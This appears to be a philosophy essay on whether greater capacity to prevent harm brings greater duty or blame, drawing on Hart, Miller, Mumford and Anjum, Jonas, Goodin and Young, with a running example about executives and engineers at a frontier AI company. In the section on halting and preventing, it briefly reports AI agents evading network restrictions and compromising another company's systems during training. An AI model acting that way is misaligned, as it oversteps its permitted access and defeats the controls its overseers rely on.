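# Capacity to prevent harm as a ground of responsibility, and the blame of those who lead AI development

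## What it means to be responsible because one could have prevented a harm

In moral philosophy, a person can be responsible for a harm that someone or something else caused. A bystander who could easily have pulled a drowning child out of a pond, but walked on, is open to criticism for the death because they could have prevented it. Some people can prevent a given harm more reliably than others, or with less sacrifice, and philosophers disagree about what follows from this greater capacity. Many hold that it gives a person a stronger duty to act. It is harder to settle whether it also makes the person more to blame if nobody acts and the harm occurs. The answer affects how to judge the executives and senior researchers of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models of their day, because several of these people warn publicly about the dangers of work they continue to direct.

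Suppose an AI company is about to start a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. An internal review has found that the resulting model may do serious harm. The chief executive can cancel the run alone. The chief scientist cannot cancel it but can delay it by refusing to take part, because nobody else could take over the work quickly. Ten engineers also work on the run, and the company could replace any one of them within days. All twelve have read the review, and none objects. The run goes ahead, and the model does the harm the reviewers feared.

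### Four senses of responsibility

Who is responsible for a harm depends on what "responsible" means. The usual starting point is the classification that the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). Hart illustrated it with a captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship, in a passage that *Responsibility in the Thought of F.A. Hayek* (Šimo, 2025) quotes in full. The captain's job made him responsible for the safety of his passengers. He was responsible for the loss of the ship, although he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. The courts found him criminally responsible for negligence, and he was morally responsible for the deaths.

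Hart sorted these uses into four concepts. Role-responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. Causal responsibility is having brought something about, and storms can have it as well as people. Liability-responsibility is being open to punishment, blame or a demand for compensation. Capacity-responsibility is having the mental abilities a person needs for such treatment to be fair. In morality, Hart's liability covers both blame and the obligation to make amends. Blame and that obligation need to be separated for a harm that someone could have prevented, which gives a slightly different list: causing the harm, being to blame for it, having the duty to put it right, and having the abilities that make someone answerable.

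All twelve people in the company helped to cause the harm. The size of each person's causal share is disputed, but no measure of it settles who is at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion that nobody had reason to expect. That person may well be blameless. Blame can also reach people who, on some accounts, caused nothing. In *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, the philosophers Mumford and Anjum argue that an omission is never a cause. If one player walks away from an evenly matched tug of war, the opposing team's pulling causes its victory, and the player's departure only allows it. Teammates may still hold the player responsible. On this view, a chief executive who merely fails to cancel a run is responsible, if at all, for something other than causing its results, whereas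 one who signs the order to start it has also acted.

A person is to blame when they are a fitting target of moral criticism for something they did or failed to do. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, reports that on the most common account among philosophers, a person is morally responsible when emotions such as resentment towards them are appropriate. Because blame comes in degrees, we can ask whether the chief executive deserves more of it than an engineer.

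The duty to put a bad situation right is separate from blame. Philosophers call this duty remedial responsibility when it falls on particular agents rather than on everyone equally, and David Miller's connection theory makes capacity one of several grounds for it. Steinhoff (2014), in *A Critique of David Miller's Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models*, quotes Miller's example of a driver who damages a parked car while rushing someone to hospital. The driver did nothing wrong but may still owe the car's owner compensation. Steinhoff rejects much of Miller's theory of group responsibility but accepts this point, which is familiar from the law. Similarly, if the AI company's board dismissed the chief executive the day after the harm, the successor would be blameless but would still have a duty to help the victims, partly because the successor would control the money and staff needed.

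Finally, a person needs certain abilities to be answerable at all. Hart listed three: understanding what law or morality requires, reasoning about it, and controlling one's conduct accordingly. A young child who causes a fire lacks them. Hart called having these abilities capacity-responsibility, a term that is easy to confuse with the capacity to prevent a harm. An engineer and a chief executive who are both sane adults equally meet this condition for blame, but only the chief executive can cancel the training run. Any argument that the chief executive is more to blame because of a greater capacity therefore has to concern what the chief executive could have done about the harm.

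Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* draws finer distinctions, separating six concepts of responsibility and explaining how they relate. On this account, tracing the causes of a harm is not enough to single anyone out, because most outcomes have many causes. The duties of particular people give us a reason to pick out, for example, a ship's captain from everything else that contributed to a wreck. This leaves open where those duties come from. One possible source is power.

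### Two readings of the maxim

"With great power comes great responsibility" became a proverb through the Spider-Man comics, which began in 1962. Peter Parker, who has just gained superhuman strength, lets a fleeing burglar run past him, and the burglar later kills Parker's uncle. The proverb fits two claims. The duty claim is that the more power a person has to prevent a harm, the greater their duty to prevent it. The blame claim is that if two people both fail to prevent a harm, the one who had more power to prevent it is more to blame.

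Mumford and Anjum argue that a person who lacks the power to do something cannot have a responsibility to do it, but that having the power does not always create one. People can talk all day without stopping, for example, but have no duty to do so. Where a duty does exist, they argue, it is greater for those who are more able to fulfil it. When a man is drowning in a lake, the strongest swimmer present has more responsibility to go in than the weaker ones, and a doctor at the scene of an accident has more responsibility to help than someone who knows only first aid. The strong swimmer is more likely to succeed and less likely to get into trouble in the water. The capacity to prevent a harm therefore includes both how well a person can prevent it and how much of a burden doing so would place on them.

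Mumford and Anjum then say that if a rich man and a poor man both ignore a famine, knowing what they morally ought to do, both are to blame, "but the richer man more". They admit that they are not sure what principle underlies this judgement. They are right to be unsure, because their claim about duty does not entail their claim about blame.

The duty claim and the blame claim rest on different kinds of reasons. Giving the strongest swimmer the greatest duty makes sense because it gives the drowning man his best chance of survival. Blame concerns past conduct, and what a particular person knew, wanted and did. Suppose a strong swimmer and a weaker one stand on the shore. Each knows he could make the rescue, and each stays out of the water from the same indifference. One can consistently hold that the strong swimmer had the greater duty and that the degree of blame depends only on knowledge,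 motive and causal share. On that view the two swimmers are equally to blame, so the duty claim is true and the blame claim is false.

Getting from duty to blame requires the further premise that neglecting a greater duty is a graver fault. Mumford and Anjum come close to asserting it when they write that the more a person is able to do, the more negligent they are in not doing it. The premise is less obvious than it sounds, because duties can be greater in several ways. The rich man's duty may be greater only in that he has to give more money. The strong swimmer's may be greater in that she has to go first, while the weak swimmer has to go only if the strong swimmer does not. It is unclear why either difference should make a failure more blameworthy. The premise is more plausible when a duty is greater because overriding it would take a weightier reason, since a person who neglects such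 a duty has less of an excuse.

In the famine example, a gift of a given size is a smaller sacrifice for the rich man than for the poor man, so the rich man's refusal may show less concern for the starving. If that is why he seems worse, his motive explains the extra blame, and his wealth matters only as evidence of that motive. The same complication recurs in other arguments of this type.

### Halting and preventing

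In the AI case, the word "power" is also ambiguous. It can mean the power to halt, which is the ability to stop work inside one's own company. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask every frontier AI company to name the person who can stop the training or deployment of a system, and they exclude people who can only recommend a stop, request a delay or publish their concerns. By this test, the chief executive in the example has the power to halt and the engineers do not. The chief scientist is somewhere between them, since a refusal would delay the project without ending it. Real chief executives have used part of this power. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the forum user StanislavKrym (2026) quotes an announcement by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that the company had put off the main training of its next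 model by at least six weeks.

A person's capacity to prevent a harm depends on how much their action would reduce its likelihood or size, and on how much the person would lose by acting. A chief executive can have complete power to halt their own company's work but little capacity to prevent the harm, because rivals may continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow its own work but not that of the others, and that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place among the leaders without making the world safer.

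Leaders of the industry make the same argument. In June 2026, the newspaper Dawn reported, Anthropic stated that a pause by one lab "is achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less" than an agreement among several, since it would mainly change which company was in front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described this as an increasingly common view among AI executives and researchers. All of them have an interest in this conclusion because it helps to justify continuing their work. Agreement from outsiders adds little, since Rosenbacke and colleagues write that they take the companies at their word. The argument may still be sound, but repeating it does not establish how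 much one company's halt would achieve, which is a factual question.

Whether one company could have prevented a harm depends a good deal on the harm. Some harms come from one company's own systems. Between May and July 2026, according to a UN-mandated panel whose findings Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise, AI agents in OpenAI's training and internal tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI could have prevented this intrusion by stopping that work early enough, whatever its competitors did. Other harms could come from any company that builds a sufficiently capable model. If one company stops while its rivals continue, it might only postpone such a harm or change its source. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also insists that the size of the risks depends heavily on the choices of the people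 who build AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single builder's choices make no difference.

A chief executive's authority inside the company can stay the same while the effectiveness of cancelling a dangerous run varies widely. Suppose that the run brings the chance of a catastrophe to 20 per cent, and that cancelling would lower it only to 18 per cent because rivals would soon train similar models. The effectiveness of cancelling is then two percentage points, which would still be a strong reason to act if the catastrophe were large enough. The chief scientist's refusal might lower the chance by half a point, and an engineer's by almost nothing. If no rival were close to training a similar model, cancelling would remove the whole risk, and its effectiveness would be 20 points.

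Having little capacity to prevent a harm does not clear a person who helped cause it. Mumford and Anjum describe two assassins who, unknown to each other, each put a lethal dose of poison in the same drink. Either could object that the victim would have died anyway, but they think this is a bad defence because each dose was enough to kill. A chief executive whose model does great damage offers the same kind of defence by replying that a competitor's model would have done the same. The reply may still count against any additional blame for failing to prevent the damage.

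An older debate concerns whether people can be to blame for what they could not avoid. Mumford and Anjum think they cannot. In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man, Jones, who decides by himself to do something that another man, Black, would otherwise have made him do. Jones had no alternative, yet he seems responsible. The twelve people in the company differ from Jones because each of them could have refused, though for some of them refusing would not have changed the outcome.

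### The central question

In real cases, people with more power to prevent a harm usually differ from others in other ways too. A chief executive usually knows more than an engineer about the company's plans, stands to gain more from their success, and sets more of the work in motion. Any of these facts might justify more blame on its own. To isolate power, suppose that the run starts only after all twelve people have entered an approval code, and that they all enter it because they want to be first to build the model. If an engineer refused, a replacement would enter the code the next day. If the chief executive refused, there would be no run, and no rival is close enough to do the same harm. The twelve people know the same things and act in the same way from the same motive, but they differ in what a refusal would have achieved.

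The central question is whether, when two people have equal knowledge, the same motive and an equal causal share in a harm, the one who had more power to prevent it is more to blame.

Even in this version, it is debatable whether the causal shares are equal. Some measures give a larger share to a person whose refusal would have stopped the outcome, and so give the chief executive a larger share than an engineer who performed the same act. Such measures already include the chief executive's power in the causal share, so counting that power again would require a separate argument.

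## Miller's connection theory: capacity as one ground of the duty to repair

Whoever is to blame for the harm in the AI company, its victims need help, and someone has to provide it. The Oxford political theorist David Miller developed an influential account of who that should be, which he calls the connection theory. He presented it in *Distributing responsibilities* (2001) as an answer to the general problem of remedial responsibility, and expanded it in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), a book about what nations owe to people elsewhere. On his view, the duty to help falls on those who have some connection to the people in need, such as having caused their plight or being able to relieve it.

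### Why someone has to be picked out

Miller starts from the condition of the victims. Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, quotes a passage in which Miller makes everything depend on whether leaving them to suffer would be morally unacceptable. Miller asks who should act only after settling that question. Iwaki (2024), in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, contrasts this with reparatory reasoning, in which one first asks who caused or profited from a loss and then charges them in proportion. Because Miller's main aim is to get the problem solved, he can give the duty to someone who merely happens to be able to help.

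People can easily agree that somebody should help and still do nothing. In *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights* (2007), Miller cites studies showing that a stranger who collapses in the street is more likely to get help if one person is passing than if six are. Onlookers take one another's inaction as evidence that nothing is seriously wrong, and as a guide to what people expect of them. Miller thinks the most important reason may be that, when several people are present, nobody in particular is responsible if the victim dies.

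A police officer could solve this problem by giving each onlooker a task. Where nobody has that authority, people need a shared norm for who should go first. Governments often behave like the onlookers. When they tried to assemble 15,000 peacekeepers for southern Lebanon in 2006, France promised 200 troops and raised the number to 2,000 only after considerable pressure.

Miller doubts that any single norm can settle who must help. He considers four for humanitarian disasters: the duty to intervene might fall on the nearest states, on those with a similar culture, on those with a historic link such as former colonial rule, or on those with the right expertise and resources. Governments have sometimes acted on each of these norms, but the norms often pick out different states. Single principles also fail among individuals. If only those at fault had to help, earthquake victims would have no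 claim on anyone, and if only friends and relatives had to, no one in a crowd of strangers would have a duty to save a drowning person.

### Six connections

In his 2007 book Miller therefore recognises several grounds for the duty. Dzah (2017), in *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice*, lists six, which the following examples illustrate:

- Causal responsibility: a climber slips on hidden ice and knocks another climber down.
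- Outcome responsibility: a factory owner decides to pour waste into a river, at a time when nobody has reason to think it harmful, and the waste does lasting damage.
- Moral responsibility, or blame: someone carrying a bookcase downstairs chats instead of watching his step, and drops it on a child's foot.
- Benefit: a man enjoys a valuable picture that his grandfather stole from another family.
- Capacity: the strongest swimmer on a river bank sees a child drowning.
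- Community: parents have a special reason to join the search for their own missing child.

Outcome responsibility, the least familiar of these, concerns the results of a person's own decisions, including results the person could not have foreseen. In *Global Justice and Climate Change* (2008), Miller holds that whoever polluted the river has to clean it up or pay compensation once the damage comes to light. The polluter may escape this duty if the waste led to the damage only very indirectly, or if the factory brought large benefits to the wider community.

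Which connection matters most depends on the case. Collins, in *Distributing States' Duties*, adapts an example of Miller's in which a mountaineer is injured and needs help getting down. If the injury is serious, the strongest member of the team should go with him, because he may need carrying. If it is minor, his closest friend may be the right person. If another climber caused the injury, that climber may owe him help. Connections can also add up. If the climber who caused the injury is the victim's sister and is very strong, she has three reasons to help. These reasons are weaker, respectively, if she caused the accident only because the rocks were slippery, if the two have been estranged for years, and if she is only slightly stronger than the others.

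Miller offers no formula for combining these reasons; Brooks quotes his statement that there is "no algorithm" and that we have to rely on our intuitions about how important each connection is. The Broker's *Humanitarian intervention the elephant in the room* contrasts Miller, who looks for the strongest connection in each case, with James Pattison, who seems to rank the principles in a fixed order. Dzah reads Miller as giving all six connections equal weight, but that would itself be a formula. It would also fit the mountaineers example badly, since friendship counts for more there when the injury is minor.

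The lack of a formula is a weakness. Jubb, in *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, objects that accounts of this kind list relevant considerations without fully explaining how to weigh them. Two people who disagree about the weights may have no way to settle their disagreement, and each may prefer the weights that leave them with the smallest burden. Miller himself observes that governments in negotiations tend to choose whichever principle of justice best serves their interests.

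Jubb instead proposes comparing the objections that different people could make to bearing a burden, and choosing the arrangement whose strongest objection is weaker than the strongest objection to any other. For example, someone who wrongfully destroys a very expensive art collection might not have to pay for all of it, because full payment could leave her unable to meet her basic needs. But Jubb admits that this method also requires an account of how serious each objection is, so it still relies on judgement. Collins defends Miller more modestly, arguing that exact weights are sometimes unnecessary because the same people owe the duty on any plausible weighting.

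### The capacity principle

Under the capacity principle, remedial responsibilities go to agents according to their capacity to discharge them. Miller, like Mumford and Anjum, gives the example of the strongest swimmer. He points out that if several people jumped in to save a drowning child, they would get in one another's way, so it is important to choose one. If the water is fast but shallow, however, the people on the bank might do better to form a human chain. He thinks it is harder to escape responsibility in that case, because someone who leaves a rescue to a single swimmer can reasonably believe that somebody else swims better, but once a chain begins to form there is seldom a good reason not to join it.

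The blog post *The Capacity to Aid* quotes Miller's worry that the capacity principle treats two factors as one: how effectively a person can help, and how much of a burden helping would be. The strongest swimmer may be afraid of the water, so that a rescue would greatly distress him, or he may dislike the attention that follows a successful rescue. If he is only slightly stronger than the next person, it is not obvious that he should be the one to go.

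Suppose the strongest swimmer has a 95 per cent chance of saving the child and the next strongest has 90 per cent, but the strongest has a heart condition and might well die in the attempt. It seems better to send the second swimmer. If the second swimmer's chance were only 10 per cent, the answer would be less clear. To apply the capacity principle, we first have to decide how much danger to a rescuer is worth accepting for a better chance of saving the child.

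The burden on the rescuer also limits the duty of rescue. Miller notes that people usually describe it as a duty to save someone at little burden to oneself, so a rescuer need not run as great a risk as the victim faces. He finds it helpful to suppose that rescuers should accept the kinds of risk they already run in daily life, for example by driving or crossing roads. The most capable person present may therefore have no duty to act. Miller accepts this consequence for humanitarian disasters, where he thinks there is sometimes a "protection gap". The victims can legitimately demand protection, but everyone who could provide it can legitimately refuse because the burden is too great.

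*The Capacity to Aid* argues that a person's capacity to help doesn't depend on how much helping would burden them. Suppose two people on a beach are equally likely to save a drowning child, but one is wearing a swimsuit and the other is wearing work clothes that the water will ruin. On the paper's view, they have the same capacity and equally strong duties. Fear would reduce a swimmer's capacity only if it made the rescue less likely to succeed, for instance because the swimmer might freeze.

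This example gives the objection less support than it seems to, because ruined clothes are trivial beside a child's life and hardly weaken anyone's duty. If the person in work clothes would instead lose a leg, the two duties would no longer look equally strong. Even in the original example, if only one person needs to go in, it makes sense for the person in the swimsuit to do it. Cost therefore affects who should act, whether or not we call it part of capacity. The objection is still a good reason to state effectiveness and cost separately. When an executive says that a company cannot stop its work, the excuse may be that stopping would not prevent the harm, or it may be that stopping would be expensive.

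A more serious complaint is that the capacity principle takes no account of how the situation arose. Suppose a bully pushed the child into the river and swims slightly less well than a passing stranger. Under the capacity principle alone, the stranger must rescue the child and the bully owes nothing. Collins gives a commercial example in *Filling Collective Duty Gaps*. In 1979 an Air New Zealand aircraft crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing 257 people. Suppose another airline, Qantas, had far more money and gained many of Air New Zealand's passengers after the crash. Qantas would then be responsible on grounds of both capacity and benefit, but it seems wrong to say that it should support the victims' families.

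How people came by their capacity can also matter. Miller notes that a country's ability to intervene in a foreign disaster depends heavily on whether it chose to build up its armed forces. Switzerland has an army designed only for national defence, so it can contribute very little to peacekeeping abroad. If duties depended only on capacity, countries that had invested in useful forces would have to do more than countries that had not.

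These examples would defeat a theory that made capacity the only ground of the duty. Williams, in *Ranking Agents of Justice*, criticises other writers for relying on capacity alone when they decide who should remedy an injustice, but Miller does not do this. He can treat the bully's fault, or Air New Zealand's part in the crash, as a connection that outweighs someone else's greater capacity. In his work on climate change, he gives capacity a limited role. He would first set apart the societies in which poverty is endemic, and then ask the others to make equal sacrifices per person, measured in lost economic growth. Capacity can still be a useful guide when a problem has many causes because, as Iwaki points out, it may be much easier to find out what someone could do to help than how much they contributed.

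### Acting first and paying later

Much of the unfairness disappears if the person who acts first doesn't have to bear the final cost. The stranger can pull the child out of the river, and the bully can pay for the stranger's ruined clothes and the child's treatment. Miller suggests a similar division for states. Governments should first agree on which state or states will intervene in a disaster, and in the longer term they might work out a scheme for spreading the costs. Germany and Japan, whose constitutions restrict military action, could perhaps contribute more to reconstruction.

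Collins draws the distinction more sharply in an example about five teenagers who do odd jobs together. One of them, Tim, is chatting while they carry a bookcase downstairs. He stumbles, and the bookcase slides down and breaks a passing child's foot. While the child is trapped, everyone should lift as hard as they can, whatever part they had in the accident. But if the duty to pay the medical bill rests only on wrongdoing, and Tim was the only one who was careless, Collins thinks Tim should pay all of it. Dawn, who took great trouble to watch her footing, should pay nothing. If the group always shared such bills equally, its members would also have less reason to be careful.

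This division helps with an objection from Brooks (2002), who argues in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* that under the connection theory a state could cause suffering elsewhere, be to blame for it, and still have no duty to remedy it. He adds that no international mechanism ensures that states with remedial responsibilities provide help, or holds culpable states to account.

Causing the suffering and being to blame for it are two of Miller's six connections, so a culpable state could escape the duty to repair only if other connections outweighed both. Miller sets no fixed weights, so he cannot rule this out, but he could reply that it is sometimes the right result. A bankrupt state cannot rebuild its neighbour's hospitals, and the patients cannot wait for its economy to recover. Dzah similarly argues that when a state responsible for historical injustice lacks the means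 to make amends, the duty passes to a group of states that have them. The offending state is still to blame, and it may owe those states repayment if it recovers. Brooks is right about the lack of enforcement, but any account of what states owe one another has the same problem. Miller himself expects many people to go unprotected because the United Nations cannot require its members to act.

Collins proposes a method for dividing the costs of a group's duty, such as a state's, among its members when several connections apply. The first step is to estimate how much each connection contributes to the group's duty, and to assign it that share of the cost. The second is to divide each share among the members according to how strongly the connection applies to them. If the duty rests on fault and capacity, and fault contributes twice as much, members bear two thirds of the cost in proportion to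 their fault and one third in proportion to their capacity.

The method is difficult to apply when the people at fault have died or cannot pay. Collins imagines that Australia owes Aboriginal people $1 billion in reparations. Half of the duty comes from wrongdoing, 30 per cent from the country's capacity to repair relations, and 20 per cent from the benefits it has received. She then supposes that no living Australian took part in the wrongdoing, though she notes that this is false. That leaves nobody at fault to pay the $500 million owed for wrongdoing. Collins would divide this amount between capacity and benefit in their existing ratio of three to two. In total, Australians would pay $600 million according to their capacity and $400 million according to how much they had benefited.

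Collins adds that capacity and benefit can cover the whole sum only if they would justify it without any appeal to wrongdoing. If they would justify no more than $500 million, the country should pay no more than that. One objection is that the victims would then receive money for the wrong reason, since their claim was that someone had wronged them. Collins accepts that the original duty would remain unfulfilled, but thinks it matters more that the victims receive as much as is feasible. On her account, guilt is not the reason people pay to make up a shortfall.

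Collins argues that using capacity in this way does not let any rich outsider take the culprit's place, because we have to specify what the duty requires. She considers a future in which Myanmar's oppression of its Rohingya minority has ended and the individual oppressors have died, but relations remain badly damaged. Australia might be the state most able to help the Rohingya, and it may have the strongest duty to give general assistance. But it has much less capacity than Myanmar to repair Myanmar's relationship with the Rohingya.

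### What the twelve people owe

Before the training run begins, there is no harm to repair. Miller considers this kind of situation in *Taking up the slack?* (2013), where many agents could avert an anticipated harm by acting together. On grounds of capacity, the AI company's chief executive has the most responsibility, followed by the chief scientist. Any single engineer has only a little, and might also lose a job by refusing.

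The ten engineers are still in a similar position to the people who could form a human chain. If all ten refused at once, finding replacements might take months. Miller's remarks about the chain suggest that an engineer should at least find out whether the others would refuse too. An engineer who assumes that the chief executive will deal with the problem behaves like an onlooker in the street.

If the chief executive will not cancel the run, the others may have to decide whether to do more than their share. Finley (*Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, 2023) counts Miller among several philosophers who think it unfair to require people to make up for others' failures. Collins quotes Miller's example, in which Bert steals Anne's money and runs away. Miller thinks it would be bizarre to require Charles to compensate her, because Bert alone is responsible for the remaining injustice.

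Collins replies that fairness among those who share a task is different from what they owe to the victims. It would be too much to ask Air New Zealand's present staff to ruin themselves to compensate the families of the dead, but it might be reasonable to ask them to forgo a pay rise. Similarly, the engineers might have to warn the public, even though the chief executive ought to have made a warning unnecessary. Charles is also a poor model for the engineers, because he had no part in the theft, whereas they are carrying out the training run.

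After the harm, different people can do different things about it. If the model is still operating, whoever can shut it down fastest should do so, and that may be an engineer with access to the servers. The chief scientist may be the best person to explain the model's behaviour to outsiders who need to protect themselves. The chief executive controls the money for compensation. A rival company might be better than any of them at containing the damage, which would give it a reason to help. But only the company that built the model can open its records.

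All twelve people are also connected to the victims through fault, because they read the review and went ahead. Collins suggests that a duty based on fault may justify imposing heavier burdens than a duty based on capacity. The twelve are therefore in a weaker position than an innocent bystander to object that repairing the harm would demand a lot of them.

Collins's method shows how the final bill might be divided. Suppose that the repairs cost $18 million, that the twelve have to pay for everything, and that fault counts twice as much as capacity. If they are all equally at fault, each owes $1 million for fault. They owe the remaining $6 million in proportion to their wealth. If the chief executive has half of the group's wealth, the chief scientist has a quarter, and the ten engineers share the rest equally, the chief executive owes a further $3 million, the chief scientist $1.5 million,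 and each engineer $150,000. The chief executive then pays $4 million in total and each engineer pays $1.15 million, although they are equally at fault.

One could question the assumption of equal fault. In Miller's example, ten travellers foolishly hire a single camel to carry their heavy bags across a desert, and it collapses when the ninth person loads her bags. He thinks the order of loading does not affect anyone's share of responsibility, because all ten are in the same position and could have predicted the result. The twelve people in the company differ in what a refusal would have achieved, and the camel example does not settle whether that difference matters.

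### Why capacity does not settle blame

In discussing climate change, Miller says that people are to blame for a harmful action only if they knew, or should have known, that it was harmful. He suggests that this clears countries of blame for the greenhouse gases they emitted before about 1985, when the danger became common knowledge. A duty based on capacity has no such condition. The strongest swimmer on the bank had nothing to do with the child's fall and may have just arrived. When we say that she should go in, we are not criticising her for anything.

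A person can owe something without being to blame, like Miller's driver who damages a parked car, or be gravely at fault but have little to contribute, like an offender who has no money.

A duty based on capacity can lead to blame later. If the strongest swimmer sees the child and walks away without a good excuse, she is to blame for walking away. Miller says something similar about the stolen picture. The thief's grandson is not to blame for the theft, but if he knows about it and keeps the picture, he is responsible for perpetuating an injustice. In both cases the criticism is for failing to put something right. This does not settle whether the criticism should be harsher when the person had a greater duty.

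Capacity in Miller's theory is the ability to repair a harm now, whereas the chief executive stands out for having been able to prevent it earlier. If the board replaces the chief executive after the harm, the greater duty based on capacity passes to a successor who could not have prevented it. The former chief executive's duty rests mainly on having helped to cause the harm and on being to blame for it. We cannot use the connection theory to work out how great that blame is, because Miller needs to know who is to blame before he can use blame as a reason for giving someone the duty.

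## The view that duties grow with power

Miller treats capacity as one of several grounds for the duty to help, and he uses it mainly to decide who should help once somebody is in need. Other philosophers give power a larger role, holding that the ability to affect what happens to other people is itself a source of duties towards them, and that these duties grow with that ability. They include duties to look ahead and prevent harm. A person can have them without having made a promise, caused any damage or accepted a position.

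Three writers made most of the case for this view. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, argued from the growth of modern technology. Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, argued from what people owe to their families and friends. Iris Marion Young, an American political theorist, wrote about injustices such as sweatshop labour, which millions of people contribute to unintentionally.

### Jonas: responsibility as a function of power

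Jonas thought that earlier moral philosophy suited people who could do relatively little harm. A medieval farmer, for example, could cheat a neighbour or ruin a field but could not change the climate. Jonas wrote in *Technology and Responsibility* (1973) that this earlier philosophy assumed that the human condition was fixed, that people could easily determine what was good for them, and that human action, and therefore responsibility, had a narrow range.

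In *The concept of responsibility*, Jonas (1981) bases his core argument on two premises. The first is that modern technology has decisively changed the nature and scope of human action. The second is that an ethical theory has to match the kinds of action, and the degree of power, that it governs. He concludes that we have to review ethical theory and, if necessary, revise it.

McKeown (2022), in *Responsibility*, describes three changes that Jonas had in mind. The effects of our actions now spread much further in space and time. They can also irreparably damage nature, which earlier ethics had treated as morally neutral. And ordinary intelligence is no longer enough to tell whether an act is wrong, because the act's effects depend on how it combines with technology, natural processes and other people's actions. Our power to act has outgrown our ability to foresee the results. Jonas's 1973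 essay therefore also supports a duty to seek knowledge adequate to our power. A manager who can release a new chemical across a continent has less excuse for not studying its effects than a farmer who tries it on one field.

*The Notion of Power in Hans Jonas' Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (Rosół, 2020) quotes Jonas's 1976 summary of his position: "Power conjoined with reason carries responsibility with it." He thought people had always understood this about their dealings with one another, but had not yet understood that their responsibility now extended to the living world and the survival of humanity, simply because they had become able to destroy both. They had this duty whether or not they consented to it. Moser (2016), in *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit*, sees this as a reversal of the traditional idea of responsibility, in which those who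 held power, such as God or a sovereign, required their subjects to justify themselves. For Jonas, the powerful have to justify themselves to those they could harm.

Jonas also distinguished three degrees of power. The first is power over nature. The second arises when technology gains its own momentum, so that its supposed owners feel compelled to keep using it. The third is the power to limit the second, and Jonas thought humanity had to acquire it before a catastrophe brought everything to a halt. By this reasoning, a company leader who says that competition makes it impossible to stop has given a reason to create a way to stop, for example by seeking an agreement with rivals.

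The argument explains why duties can expand. Nobody could have had a duty to protect the climate when nobody could affect it, so gaining power removes the excuse of inability. But having a power does not always create a duty, as Mumford and Anjum observed. Jonas also needs the premise that what lies within our power is valuable, which is easy to accept when it is the survival of humanity. He writes mostly about humanity as a whole. McKeown notes that he gave statesmen a particular role, but this does not give a rule for dividing the duty among individuals.

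### Goodin: duties to those who are vulnerable to us

Such a rule is easier to find in Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). He starts with duties that almost everyone accepts, such as those to family, friends and clients. Goodin thinks we have these duties because these people depend on us and are particularly vulnerable to what we do, not because we have committed ourselves through promises, vows or contracts. A baby, for example, has made no agreement with its parents. Many strangers are also vulnerable to our choices, so if vulnerability explains the duties we already accept, we should accept duties to those strangers too. Goodin extends the argument to foreigners, future generations and animals.

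The blog post *The Vulnerability Principle* states the resulting rule that people acquire special responsibilities to protect others to the extent that those others are specially vulnerable to, or dependent on, their choices. In this sense, a person is always vulnerable to somebody in particular. An airline passenger who stops breathing is vulnerable to a doctor on board in a way that he is not vulnerable to a philosopher who has never learned resuscitation. The post quotes Goodin as saying that the duty falls on a particular person because of "your special ability to help" as well as the victim's need. The passenger's vulnerability to the doctor is also the doctor's power over what happens to him, so a duty that grows with vulnerability also grows with power.

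The victims' own abilities matter as well. In the blog post's variation on the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will hit either five people who can step off the track or one who is lying unconscious. It is better to send the trolley towards the five, because only the unconscious person depends on somebody else.

Goodin's principle gives a plausible account of the AI company's dangerous training run. The future victims are more vulnerable to the chief executive than to any one engineer. They are less vulnerable to the chief executive if a rival is about to release a similar model.

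Vulnerability probably does not fully explain special duties. Suppose a father can save either his own drowning daughter or another man's, but not both. The two girls are equally vulnerable to him at that moment, yet most people would think he should save his own. Goodin could reply that the daughter also relies on her father in ways the other girl does not, but it is hard to believe that this is the only reason. Still, if the other girl were alone in the water, the father would have a duty to save her, in large part because he could.

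Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), calls such a duty a task-responsibility, meaning that a person has to see to it that a certain result comes about but can choose how. Someone responsible for feeding a dog may leave the feeding to somebody else, but has to make sure an arrangement exists, check from time to time that it is working, and change it if it isn't. An owner who never checked has been irresponsible even if the dog survives on the neighbours' rubbish. Similarly, a chief executive who leaves safety testing to a department has to find out whether the tests are any good.

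Goodin thinks people should be given different tasks largely because their capacities differ. Someone who fails in a task is then open to blame, but how much depends on how important the task was and how badly they performed it, rather than simply on their capacity. He describes a child who dies of neglect after its parents' divorce. The neighbours could see the neglect over a long period, and their failure to report it was more likely to lead to disaster than a public health visitor's failure to make a brief inspection. Goodin nevertheless holds the health visitor more responsible, because it was the visitor's job to detect neglect.

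### Young: deciding what each person should do

Young's theory is designed for harms that come from a very large number of ordinary actions. A shopper buys a cheap shirt, a retailer looks for the lowest price, and a factory owner keeps wages down to win the order. Each may be following accepted rules, but together their actions leave the people who sew the shirts under a constant threat of exploitation. Young calls this structural injustice. Schiff explains in *Power and Responsibility* (2009) that it exists when social processes systematically threaten large groups with domination, or deprive them of the means to develop their abilities, while widening the opportunities of others.

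Young contrasts two models of responsibility. Under the liability model, people are responsible for a harm if their faulty actions caused it and they acted voluntarily and with adequate knowledge. This model works well for cases such as one person hitting another. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the processes behind an injustice shares a responsibility to change those processes. They can fulfil this responsibility only by acting together.

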